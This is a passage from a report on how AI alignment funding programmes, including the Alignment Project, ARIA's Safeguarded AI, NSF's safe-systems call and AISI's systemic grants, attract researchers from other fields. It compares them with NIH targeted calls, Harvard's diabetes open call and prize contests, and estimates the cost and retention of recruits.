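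More simply, the institute could send each rejected applicant a short email asking whether the project went ahead anyway, which needs no comparison between groups. If 12 of the 41 rejected projects did, the best estimate would be that about 29% of such projects do not depend on the grant, with a range from about 18% to 45%. That range is wide, but the result would bear directly on additionality. The institute could also ask those who dropped their projects whether they had found another alignment question or gone back to their old work.

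Outside researchers would struggle to do any of this, because the institute has published the names of the winners but not of the applicants who narrowly missed out. The institute would have to run the study itself or give an independent evaluator access to the applications, with the applicants' consent.

### What a lasting recruit might cost

Until someone does such a study, any estimate of the cost of recruiting an outsider depends on guesses. Suppose 30 of the 60 projects each funded one newcomer to alignment, and a third of those newcomers would have entered the field anyway, leaving 20 whom the grant brought in. If half of those 20 are still in the field some years after the grant, the call has gained 10 lasting recruits. Dividing the whole £27 million by 10 gives £2.7 million per recruit.

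That figure counts all the grant money as a recruiting expense, including grants to insiders, and assigns no value to the research itself. One alternative is to count only the entrants' grants. At the average of £450,000, the 30 grants cost £13.5 million, or £1.35 million per lasting recruit. A funder who thinks the research was worth most of what it cost might count only a fifth of the total, £5.4 million, as a recruiting expense, or £540,000 per lasting recruit.

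The guesses about people matter just as much, as these invented cases show:

| Entrants | Would have come anyway | Share of the rest who stay | Lasting recruits | Cost each if charging £27m | Charging £13.5m | Charging £5.4m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 10 | £2.7m | £1.35m | £0.54m |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5 | £5.4m | £2.7m | £1.08m |
| 30 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 15 | £1.8m | £0.9m | £0.36m |
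| 40 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 20 | £1.35m | £0.68m | £0.27m |
| 12 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1 | £27m | £13.5m | £5.4m |

The highest cost in the table is 100 times the lowest, and people outside the institute know too little about the grantees to rule out most of the cases. The lowest cost, £270,000, would compare well with the cost of training a researcher from scratch. The highest, £27 million, would be far too much if recruitment were the only aim.

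If a funder counts only the entrants' own grants, at £450,000 each, the number of entrants does not affect the cost per lasting recruit. That cost is £450,000 divided by the share of entrants who would not have come without the grant, then divided by the share of those who stay. With the first set of guesses, it is £450,000 ÷ 2/3 ÷ 1/2, or £1.35 million, whether there were 12 entrants or 40. On this way of counting, the funder most needs to know what share of entrants the grant brought in and what share of those stay, and a list of awardees cannot show either.

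Junior researchers could change the result considerably. If each of the 60 projects also hired one newcomer, and a quarter of them came because of the grant and then stayed, the call would gain 15 lasting recruits on top of the original 10. Dividing the full £27 million among all 25 lowers the cost per lasting recruit from £2.7 million to £1.08 million. An evaluation that followed only the professors would miss more than half of the lasting recruits.

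Smaller grants could also reduce the cost of each lasting recruit. Each of the four Canadian projects receives $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars, and Brooks says that a second year is possible. If two thirds of such grantees would not have entered alignment without the grant, and half of those stayed, each lasting recruit would cost $495,000. But a year is a short time to learn a new subject and publish in it, so fewer might stay. If only a quarter of those recruits stayed, the cost would double to $990,000, which at recent exchange rates is less than half of £1.35 million. Unless the share who stay is much lower than that, a funder that cares mainly about recruitment would do better to make more short grants.

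## What do open calls in other sciences show about drawing in outsiders?

The cost of a lasting recruit to alignment depends on how readily researchers change subject and how many of them stay. The Alignment Project is too recent to show either, but funders in other sciences have been trying to redirect researchers for longer. The most useful evidence comes from medical research and from companies' contests to solve technical problems, though none of it concerns mathematicians moving into AI.

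### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets many applicants choose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work.

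He looked at which scientists applied to which calls. The calls differed in how much money they offered and how close they were to each scientist's earlier work. If a scientist is equally likely to apply for a share of $2 million on a familiar topic and a share of $8 million on a less familiar one, the extra $6 million is just enough to make up for the trouble of changing topic.

Myers measured closeness with an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine that compares the topics in two documents. Shared topics raise the score, and rare ones raise it more. A shared topic found in one paper in 1,000 adds ten times as much as an equally prominent one found in one paper in 100. The algorithm compares only words, so a scientist who changed only vocabulary would seem to have changed research direction.

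A larger pot attracts more rivals, which makes it less appealing to each applicant, so a simple comparison would understate the effect of funding. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals each scientist should have expected and held that number constant.

His data covered roughly 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, 0.055% of pairings led to an application. In one version of his model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 0.175 percentage points, while a funding pot one standard deviation larger raised it by only 0.041 points.

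Shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a 2018 version of the paper. Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract in *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Its possible next projects, from nearest to furthest, are a dengue vaccine tested in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. Each step is about one standard deviation, and even the furthest project would keep the team in virology. Ines, the invented sensor theorist, would have to move much further to study how people judge legal contracts.

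In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, written for a general audience, Myers (2019) also reports that scientists would expect roughly $4 million before making a 30% change in their research. That is more than any common type of NIH grant provides, and several times the average Alignment Project grant.

Yet Myers says changes of this size are common in his data. The most likely explanation is that the $4 million describes a typical scientist, while the people who move are those who find it unusually easy. Some will already have had a collaborator in the new field or have become bored with the old one. A call can recruit such people with ordinary amounts of funding. They are also the people most likely to have moved without it, so a call that recruits cheaply may add few researchers who would not have come anyway.

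The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of closeness. If alignment calls work the same way, most of the outsiders they attract will come from neighbouring fields. Of the ten Alignment Project grants examined earlier, five went to machine learning researchers and one to people outside both fields. This fits the pattern, although the reviewers' preferences could have produced the same result.

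Myers compared NIH grants in the same research area and period and found that grants from targeted calls were about 9% larger in their first year than other grants. Among scientists who held both kinds, the difference was about 22%.

To find out what the grants achieved, Myers used a quirk of the NIH system. Panels organised by type of science score the proposals, but institutes organised by disease pay for them, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of winning if one institute has more money to spend. Myers used these differences to compare winners and losers across 29,488 ordinary applications and 4,949 targeted ones. Winners of targeted grants published more than similar applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call.

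In the 2018 abstract, Myers concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were "quite similar". The published article is more favourable to directed research, whose extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Myers measured this gain in publications, which may or may not help patients. The two kinds of grant also had nearly the same effect on the standing of the journals where winners published.

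These results support targeted funding, but the same data are less encouraging about newcomers. "New investigators", NIH's term for people who have not yet won one of its major research grants, made up 20% of applicants to targeted calls and 26% of ordinary applicants. This is only a rough sign that targeted calls favour established scientists, because a new investigator may have worked on the topic for years.

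Drawing researchers into alignment would probably cost less than redirecting biomedical scientists. A biologist who changes direction may need new equipment, and single instruments often cost more than $100,000. A complexity theorist needs little more than time and people to talk to. NIH staff also told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so those calls may cover subjects that scientists would otherwise avoid. Alignment may be more attractive, since the UK call drew 800 applications. An NIH call also names one narrow subject, while a broad call lets applicants pick the question nearest to their own work.

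Other differences suggest the opposite. Most of the moves in Myers's data were within biomedicine, between fields that share methods, journals and ideas about what counts as a good result. A number theorist who takes up alignment would have to learn which problems matter and would lose the advantage of a reputation in number theory. The work may also have less impact, since research tends to have less impact when it is far from a scientist's past topics, an effect that Stein and colleagues (2025) call the "pivot penalty".

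The dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to how large an alignment grant should be. The finding that closeness outweighs money is more likely to apply to alignment, because it reflects years of specialised training, which mathematicians also have. Myers says he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. The Alignment Project did not fill that gap, because its grants could not pay for training.

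### Harvard's open call on diabetes

Harvard Medical School ran a smaller experiment that came closer to deliberate recruitment. In 2010, its research centre Harvard Catalyst tried to bring new people into the study of type 1 diabetes. Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), who all helped design the experiment, describe it in *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School*.

Harvard split the usual grant process into parts. One group proposed research questions, another judged them, and a third offered to do the research. Outsiders could take part at each stage.

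| Stage | Invited | Took part | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a question | More than 250,000 people | 163 people | About 42% were new to the field and the problem |
| Judge the questions | Harvard medical faculty | 142 reviewers | Four of six groups were not diabetes specialists |
| Offer to do the research | More than 1,000 matched scientists, plus general advertising | 31 teams | 14 of the 23 matched leaders were new to diabetes |
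| Receive a grant | – | 7 teams | 5 had a leader or co-leader new to diabetes |

In the contest, Harvard asked entrants what still had to be learned to cure the disease. They had six weeks and needed neither a solution nor a laboratory. After removing duplicates and incomplete entries, Harvard had 150 to judge. Only 9% of entrants said they knew the problem intimately.

Entrants spent an average of 27 hours on their questions, or about 4,400 hours in total. The prizes totaled $30,000, just under $7 per hour, so money was probably not the main attraction. About 46% of entrants had type 1 diabetes or had a friend or relative with it. Alignment has no equivalent group of patients, friends and relatives, but worry about advanced AI might motivate some outsiders in a similar way.

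The questions differed from existing research. A librarian tagged each one with standard medical subject headings, and Guinan and colleagues compared the headings with those of 150 randomly chosen papers on type 1 diabetes, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, the questions shared 208 headings with the papers, while two random sets of papers shared 306 with each other. The smaller overlap shows that the entrants were thinking about different things, but not that their ideas were better, since a question from someone who had misunderstood the disease would also look unusual.

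Harvard's reviewers scored the entries for quality without knowing who had written them, and they disagreed a great deal. Harvard had sorted the reviewers into six groups by seniority and closeness to diabetes research, and only four entries ranked in the top tenth for more than one group. The 12 winners, chosen by average score, included a geologist with diabetes, a retired dentist and an undergraduate.

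Guinan and colleagues also calculated how often a conventional panel of three reviewers, funding a tenth of the entries, would have chosen the ones that all 142 reviewers together ranked highest. The panel would have funded the top-ranked entry 81% of the time and the fifth-ranked entry 56% of the time. For the entries ranked sixth to fifteenth, which were also in the top tenth, the chance fell from 44% to about 26%.

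If the Alignment Project's reviewers disagreed as much as Harvard's, many applications near the cutoff were accepted or rejected by luck. The applicants who narrowly missed would then be a fairer comparison group, but the institute would also have turned away some good outsiders by chance.

Harvard then grouped the winning questions into five themes, and a charity, the Leona Helmsley Trust, provided $1 million for research on them. Harvard advertised the grants in the normal way, but it also used a computer program to compare the themes with its medical faculty's publications and find people who had studied something relevant, whether or not it involved diabetes. The program found more than 1,000 scientists, and Harvard emailed them all.

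At most about 2% of these scientists led a proposal. That is still some 40 times the average rate in Myers's data, where a scientist had a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. The comparison is rough, because Harvard had picked people whose work was relevant and asked them to compete only with colleagues. But it suggests that a personal invitation based on what someone has published is worth adding to a public announcement. Geoffrey Irving's post to the Lean forum did something similar by hand. A funder could do it systematically by comparing its alignment questions with recent papers in, say, complexity theory.

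Harvard gave a random half of the scientists the names of two or three colleagues with complementary skills and suggested that they apply together. Guinan and colleagues do not report whether these introductions helped. The result would be useful to anyone who wants to pair mathematicians with alignment researchers.

A conventional panel, mainly of diabetes experts, chose the seven teams that won grants of $150,000. Five of the teams had a leader or co-leader with little history in diabetes research, so experts in a field will sometimes fund newcomers to it. This count cannot be used to calculate a success rate for the 14 outsiders who led proposals, because established diabetes researchers may have led some of the five teams with an outsider as co-leader.

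Those outsiders were also closer to the field they entered than the ones alignment funders hope to attract. They worked in the life sciences at the same university, and Harvard chose them because they already knew something relevant. An immunologist who takes up diabetes, a disease in which the immune system attacks the pancreas, can keep most of her methods and many of her ideas. The Harvard call is therefore good evidence that specialists from nearby fields will apply and can win. It provides no evidence about the later steps, because Guinan and colleagues wrote while the teams were still at work and report neither research results nor how many people stayed in diabetes research.

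### Why outsiders can win contests

A company that cannot solve a technical problem can publish it and offer a prize for a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) call this broadcast search in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*. They studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, the website Harvard used for its diabetes contest. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of these problems, sometimes for years.

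The site had up to 80,000 registered solvers. Of these, 14,659 downloaded at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted a solution. The firms judged 49 of the problems (about 30%) solved and paid 59 people.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 and asked how far the problem lay from their own expertise. The further away it was, the more likely they were to have won. Women also did better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this, because women in science are more often shut out of the inner circles of their fields and so may see problems differently.

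People choose which contests to enter, so the winners could simply be those who enter only when they are confident. To allow for this, the study used a two-stage model that first estimated who would submit a solution and then, taking that into account, who would win. The measure of distance is weaker. Solvers rated it themselves after the contest, and someone who has just won a prize for a chemistry problem may understate how much chemistry they knew beforehand.

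The proposed explanation is that a problem can be hard from one point of view and easy from another. In polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance and direction from the centre, a circle is *r* = 5. In ordinary coordinates, the same circle is *x*² + *y*² = 25. Someone who knew only one system might struggle with shapes that suit the other. In one case that Jeppesen and Lakhani cite, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem that the firm posting it could not.

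Any one outsider is still unlikely to have the right tool, so a broadcast works by reaching many of them. If each of 300 outsiders independently had a one in 200 chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (199/200)³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

Drawing in outsiders only helps if the organiser can recognise the right answer. InnoCentive's staff worked with each firm to write, in advance, a two- or three-page statement of what a solution had to do. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat such criteria as essential to the method. Their historical example is the British prize of 1714 for finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, expected an astronomer to find the answer, but the practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, a carpenter. Because the prize specified the accuracy required, the judges could test the clock regardless of its maker's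 trade.

Without such a test, a large crowd becomes a problem. Suppose all 300 outsiders submit an answer, and reviewers accept every right answer but also one in 50 of the wrong ones. They would accept six wrong answers, on average, for every one or two right ones. Attracting more outsiders would not improve that ratio.

Some alignment questions do have answers that others can check. For example, UK AISI asks whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs exponential time, and other theorists can check a proof or counterexample regardless of who wrote it. The contest evidence applies fairly well to such questions. It applies much less to whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real language models, or whether an oversight method will still work on systems not yet built. Reviewers have to judge proposals on these questions by their plausibility, and outsiders who lack the field's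 background may find it harder to sound plausible.

**Reusing old solutions.** Contests also require less from outsiders than research grants do. In an earlier working paper on broadcast search, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) found that solvers relied mainly on existing solutions. The winners often worked at the edge of the problem's field or outside it, and applied something they already knew.

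Contests can draw in outsiders even though Myers found that scientists are very reluctant to move to a new subject, partly because a contest winner does not have to move. A physicist can spend a few weeks applying a familiar method to a chemical problem, collect the prize and go back to physics, so the contest achieves transfer without retention.

Alignment funders could use prizes to get some of the work they want, such as settling a precise mathematical question. They would pay only the running costs if nobody succeeded, and the winner would not have to give up another career. But contests attract people who think they already have most of the answer. They are less suited to questions that take a year of study to understand, because researchers need money before they have anything to show. Entrants also risk working unpaid. On InnoCentive, 934 of the 993 people who submitted solutions won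 nothing.

Karim Lakhani co-wrote the contest studies and the account of the Harvard experiment, so these works are less independent of each other than findings from three separate teams would be. He also joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after he and Jeppesen finished their analysis, but they disclose this and it doesn't invalidate the results.

### Whether scientists stay

Of these studies, only Myers measures retention. Winners of NIH's targeted grants at first produced more than similar applicants who lost, and their work was closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years.

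That is about how long the money lasted. In Myers's data, the average grant was worth roughly $1.9 million over its life and $400,000 in its first year, which implies almost five years of funding. The effect faded even though winners could apply to renew their grants. If alignment grants work the same way, a two-year grant might redirect a researcher for little more than two years. Without a second round, the Alignment Project's grantees will find it harder to continue.

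The gap between winners and losers can close for two reasons, though. In an invented example, 50% of winners and 20% of losers are working on the subject two years after the decision. If both figures are 20% after five years, winners have left the subject. If both are 50%, losers have moved into it by other means, and the grants only helped winners start sooner. The grants have left no lasting difference between the groups in either case, but the second outcome is much better for the field.

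Given Myers's result, the earlier guess that half of the entrants brought in by a grant would stay looks optimistic. The result is not decisive, because NIH designed its calls to get particular research done and many winners already worked close to the subject. A scheme designed to move people between fields might keep more of its entrants.

In 2018, NIH's National Institute on Aging began to offer extra money to scientists with NIH grants on other subjects if they added a component on Alzheimer's or a related dementia. By 2022, when NIH published a *Notice of Special Interest* on the scheme, several other institutes had joined, including those for eye disease, heart disease and alcohol abuse. With this money, a scientist who studies blood vessels in the eye could look for signs of dementia in them without giving up her main project.

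This design fits Myers's findings because scientists make only a small move and keep their laboratory, staff and main grant. A maths funder could do the same for alignment by offering a statistician with a grant on correlated errors an extra year's salary for an assistant to study the errors of human judges. However, the recipient can still return to the old project. A supplement also makes relabelling easy, since the scientist has to add only one component to work already under way.

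Kramer (2022), who works on grants at the National Institute on Aging, reports that the supplements were very warmly received and have stayed popular. That shows scientists wanted the money. To measure retention, NIH could check how many recipients later applied for a full Alzheimer's grant, and compare them with scientists who held similar grants but never took a supplement.

A second scheme reserves money for newcomers. NIH expects applicants to its *Small Research Grant Program for the Next Generation of Researchers in AD/ADRD* to be experts in their own field who have never had a major award for research on Alzheimer's or related dementias. It also expects to give at least half of the grants to early-career scientists. In a related call, NIH invited people trained in medical and surgical fields outside neurology.

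NIH's test for a newcomer is easy to apply because the agency knows whom it has funded. But someone who had published on Alzheimer's for a decade with other funding would also pass. A test based on publications, like this report's definition of an outsider, would exclude that person but take longer to check. The Alignment Project used neither test, though it could have set aside some grants for people with no earlier alignment papers and compared their progress with that of the insiders.

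## How have other government programmes for safe AI drawn in outsiders?

In April 2024, more than a year before the Alignment Project opened, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited mathematicians and other theorists to work on Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme built around a single technical plan. ARIA is a British public funder that backs ambitious and risky research, and it later became a partner in the Alignment Project. The US National Science Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute have run looser schemes, in which applicants chose their own projects.

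### The plan behind Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out its plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Developers mostly check AI systems with tests, which cover only a finite number of situations. If each of 40 power lines in an electricity grid can be either working or broken, the grid has about 1.1 trillion possible states. A million tests would cover roughly one in a million of those states, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them.

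Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on that grid. Under Dalrymple's plan, there would be four steps:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves, including what they are unsure about.
2. The people with a stake in the grid agree on what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept.
3. The company trains a controller, and a second AI system searches for a proof that the risk stays below the limit from every starting condition in the model.
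4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the company switches the controller on only if the proof passes.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. One of his sample requirements is that the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm to anyone who would have been safe if it had done nothing.

Nobody has to understand how the controller works or how the second system found its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The plan is therefore alignment research that could apply to systems more capable than their overseers. But it depends heavily on the model, so if the engineers left out floods, the proof would not cover them.

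Theorists had the task of writing the model. Engineers describe electric currents with differential equations, and random breakdowns with Markov chains, which give the probability of moving from one state to another. Dalrymple wanted a single language that could express both and join them. A model of an epidemic could then feed into a model of the grid, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity. Category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, seemed suited to this.

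### Whom ARIA invited

ARIA's call for theorists, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for 10 to 16 awards, or roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each. ARIA planned another £1.9 million for a second year, so about 9% of the programme's budget would go to theory. Individuals, universities, companies and charities could apply, and they had nearly seven weeks to write a full proposal.

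ARIA listed 11 themes it would welcome, at least six of them from category theory. A specialist in string diagrams, which show processes as boxes joined by wires, would have found her subject on the list and did not need to know the other concepts in the call. ARIA thought mathematical modellers had split into groups unfamiliar with each other's ideas, and it wanted the programme to bring them together. ARIA had already suggested a connection between a mathematician's work and AI, whereas the Alignment Project expected her to find it herself.

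Applicants had to define their problem precisely enough that the criteria for solving it could, in principle, be written in a proof-checking language such as Lean. They also had to explain how it differed from "the normal course of their research going forward were it not for ARIA". This second requirement directly addresses additionality and makes it harder to relabel existing research. Applicants can still exaggerate the difference, but they have to describe it in writing, and ARIA can later compare that description with their papers.

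ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time and to let early-career researchers lead projects. It also invited people who make mathematics videos and tutorials to help explain the theory to engineers. But like the Alignment Project, it gave applicants no credit for being new to AI safety.

ARIA expected the theorists it funded to meet every quarter and adjust their definitions to fit together. It also planned a confidential survey, twice a year, to find out which teams were using each other's results. ARIA wanted the survey and its other measures to approximate each team's Shapley value. In game theory, this is the amount a member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. If two teams' theorems are useless separately but worth 10 points together, each team gets 5. A team would get nothing for a theorem that was useless alone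 and that nobody could build on, even if it was elegant.

### Who joined

ARIA funded more theory teams than it had planned. Its *Funded projects* lists at least 18, most of them led by computer scientists and mathematicians. Vanessa Kosoy, who had published on alignment for years, is the clearest insider. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe had done related work, using neural networks to help prove that physical systems are stable. Most of the others had worked on programming languages, probability or category theory.

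David Corfield, another grantee, is a philosopher of mathematics. In an online discussion of who was applying category theory to AI, he told the others that the programme employed many more category theorists than they had counted (Carlson, Corfield and Baez, 2025, *Category Theory*). ARIA also funded six teams with backgrounds in economics, law, policy, social science and practical philosophy, who are studying how the technology should fit into society, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

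Safeguarded AI therefore reached well beyond AI research, and probably further than the Alignment Project did, if the ten grants examined earlier are typical. But many of its theorists could stay close to their earlier work. Dalrymple's published plan cited earlier papers by at least four people who later led theory projects: Abate, Amar Hadzihasanovic, Sam Staton and Fabio Zanasi. Kyle Myers found that biomedical scientists mostly apply for funding close to their past work. ARIA brought its programme closer to these theorists' work by adopting a plan that already used their methods.

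Money seems to have mattered. In *Category Theorists in AI*, John Baez (2025), a mathematical physicist who follows the field closely, wrote that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". He was describing AI as a whole, and one observer's remark doesn't establish what any particular grantee would have done without the money. Some people in the field had also wanted practical uses for their mathematics long before ARIA existed. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, Wolchover (2026) quotes Baez's wish in 2011 to study "something slightly more earthy".

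There are signs that the teams worked together. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, reported that 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol in August 2025, and about 60 people met in Edinburgh that November. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects, published a paper on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction, so finding one proves that the system is stable. Capucci and Myers study how to build such a proof for a large system from proofs about its parts, the kind of result Dalrymple's plan needed. But they come from the same small field and might have written the paper anyway.

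According to *ACT for modeling*, programmers are also putting theoretical ideas from Topos Research UK, where David Jaz Myers works, into CatColab, a platform for building scientific models together. CatColab is intended for scientists in general, which makes the work more useful but also makes it harder to say how much of it is alignment research.

By September 2026, 11 of those 18 theory projects were active and seven had closed. ARIA had always planned to narrow the theory work after the first year, so a project's closure does not necessarily mean it failed. Kosoy's project is among those that closed, which leaves few experienced alignment researchers on the theory side. Recent publications by the leads of the closed projects would show what they work on now, which would be good evidence about retention.

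### A plan that changed after people had joined

In the last step of the original plan, one author was to combine the theorists' work into a single, dissertation-length definition of the new language. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, names David Jaz Myers as the intended author and adds that this "would be a huge job". Dalrymple had changed the plan by the time the post appeared.

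ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the plan required, such as AI systems that could write in the new language and search for proofs. In November 2025 it abandoned the competition for this money shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of these abilities anyway. He had thought he would probably choose no winner.

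Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, then replaced him as director. *Safeguarded AI*, the new plan she published in May 2026, moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She also thought countries were less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software, hardware designs and scientific models that people can verify.

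The first uses will be in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a second round of funding for physical systems such as electricity grids but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives one reason, which is that the agency no longer believed developers might keep dangerous AI systems from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper is of limited use if people can get the same AI without one.

ARIA has since opened a rolling call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while another team tries to break what they build, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding notice. The call suits security engineers and people who write formal proofs about software, and a pure mathematician would probably need to join one of their teams.

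ARIA said the theorists' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same, so they could keep working on the same mathematics even as its main use changed. Some of the new uses are still relevant to alignment. A program that checks proofs gives an AI model feedback that is hard to cheat, because the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case, not just the tested ones. But a verified firewall for a water company, which is close to Dalrymple's own example, is ordinary security, because it keeps attackers out whether or not any AI system does what its developers intend.

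The funder's shift towards cybersecurity makes retention harder to judge. A theorist who joined the programme in 2024 to help build gatekeepers and stays until it ends in 2027 might by then be contributing mainly to cybersecurity. She would not have left alignment in the usual sense, because the change of focus was the funder's decision.

The founder, Dalrymple, has also changed his approach. *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes his turn from formal verification towards an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He still advises the programme. Researchers who join a focused programme rely on the judgement of a few people, who may change their minds before the research is finished.

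### The American call for safe systems that learn

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) let applicants choose the technical approach. Its 2023 programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years for research on any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a medical device. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total. American universities and non-profits could apply for up to $1.5 million per project.

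Every proposal needed four sections with set headings, and NSF would return it unread if one was missing:

- Under "Components", applicants described the parts of the system that learn.
- Under "Rationale", they explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it was critical.
- Under "Safety Plan", they stated their assumptions about the environment and how they would measure safety.
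- Under "Validation", they explained how they would check their guarantees in simulations, prototypes or real systems.

Grants above $800,000 also had to include experiments on an actual learning system. A statistician with a theorem that might be relevant to cars would have needed to tell NSF which system it would help keep safe and test whether its assumptions held in that system, probably with an engineer.

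NSF also ruled out some common ways of relabelling other work as safety research. It would not fund work that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, or that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety. But it defined safety broadly, to include robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resilience to rare events, so researchers in those areas could apply without changing their subject. No required section of the proposal covered what they would have studied without the grant.

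The first awards gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million. NSF's summaries suggest that most went to established fields close to alignment. Only two projects focus on AI that generates text or other content. In one, Harvard University will look for theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT do not stray from their intended behaviour. In the other, two universities will develop ways to enforce constraints on what a model generates. The remaining nine cover topics such as robots, self-driving cars, power systems and inputs unlike a model's training data.

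In one project, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina will design a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". Engineers developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. It pairs a complicated controller with a simple, reliable one that takes over if the complicated one is about to do something unsafe. The new project aims to let such systems adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. That could be a substantial advance, but it extends a line of research that safety engineers had followed for decades. Dalrymple's plan also draws on a version of Simplex, so two governments were paying for extensions of the same idea within a year or so of each other.

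NSF lists the projects' titles and universities but not the researchers' names or earlier publications, and no public evaluation seems to have compared the projects with the same people's previous work. Making that comparison would require looking up each project leader. The titles suggest that the programme attracted researchers from fields close to alignment and gave them a reason to think about whole systems. They show little sign of mathematicians coming from fields unconnected to AI or engineering.

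### Small grants for risks in society

The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, was aimed at a wider group. It offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for work on the risks of using AI in places such as hospitals, courts and financial markets. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the scheme received more than 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 of them, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the institute chose 20.

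The winners included a research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and two maritime and robotics companies working with King's College London. Other projects examine AI agents in judicial decisions and ways to investigate accidents involving AI. These winners work in fields far from machine learning theory, but they could apply because the institute asked about AI in workplaces and professions they already knew. For example, an expert on industrial accidents did not need to take up a new field to ask what happens when a chemical plant starts using AI.

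Judging by their titles, about five of the 20 projects concern how AI systems themselves choose or behave, including three on how AI agents cooperate or compete. The rest mainly concern how people and institutions use AI, so most of the work is not alignment research. The scheme shows that a public call can attract many outsiders when they can keep working in their own subject. It is weaker evidence that they would take up alignment.

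One project comes close to what the Alignment Project hoped for. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, are studying how AI should handle hard choices. Chang has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, yet they are not equal. Someone might think that neither a career in law nor one in music is better, and still think so if law paid £1,000 a year more. If the two careers were exactly equal, the extra money would make law the better choice. An AI system that scores every option on a single scale cannot represent this, and will always pick the higher score, even when it might do better to ask a person. Chang's idea from moral philosophy could become part of alignment research if she and Hawes can build it into how a machine decides.

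The institute planned for 12 months of work, and its AISI grants page describes the projects without reporting findings. The 62 unfunded shortlisted proposals would make a larger comparison group than the Alignment Project's 41. But there are only 20 winners, so on the same assumptions as before, an evaluator could reliably detect a gap only if it were at least about 35 percentage points, compared with 27 for the Alignment Project.

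Canada funded its researchers through the Alignment Project instead of running a separate alignment call. Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute up to $1 million for Canadian research. The four Canadian grants described earlier total $660,000 in their first year, so the contribution could also cover some second-year funding. This is a cheap way for a small country to use another government's publicity and reviewers. Canada's participation adds no independent evidence about recruitment, because its researchers answered the same call.

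### What each kind of programme demands of a mathematician

Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project both wanted theorists, so they make a useful comparison.

| | Focused: Safeguarded AI's theory call | Broad: the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a problem | Choose something the plan might need | Find any question that matters for alignment |
| Learning about AI | Little at first, since other teams handle it | Enough to judge whether the question matters |
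| Showing the work is new | Explain how it differs from research already planned | Show that it goes beyond a small improvement on existing work |
| Working with others | Fit definitions and results to those of other teams | Optional for most projects |
| Main risk | The funder changes the plan | The question turns out not to matter |

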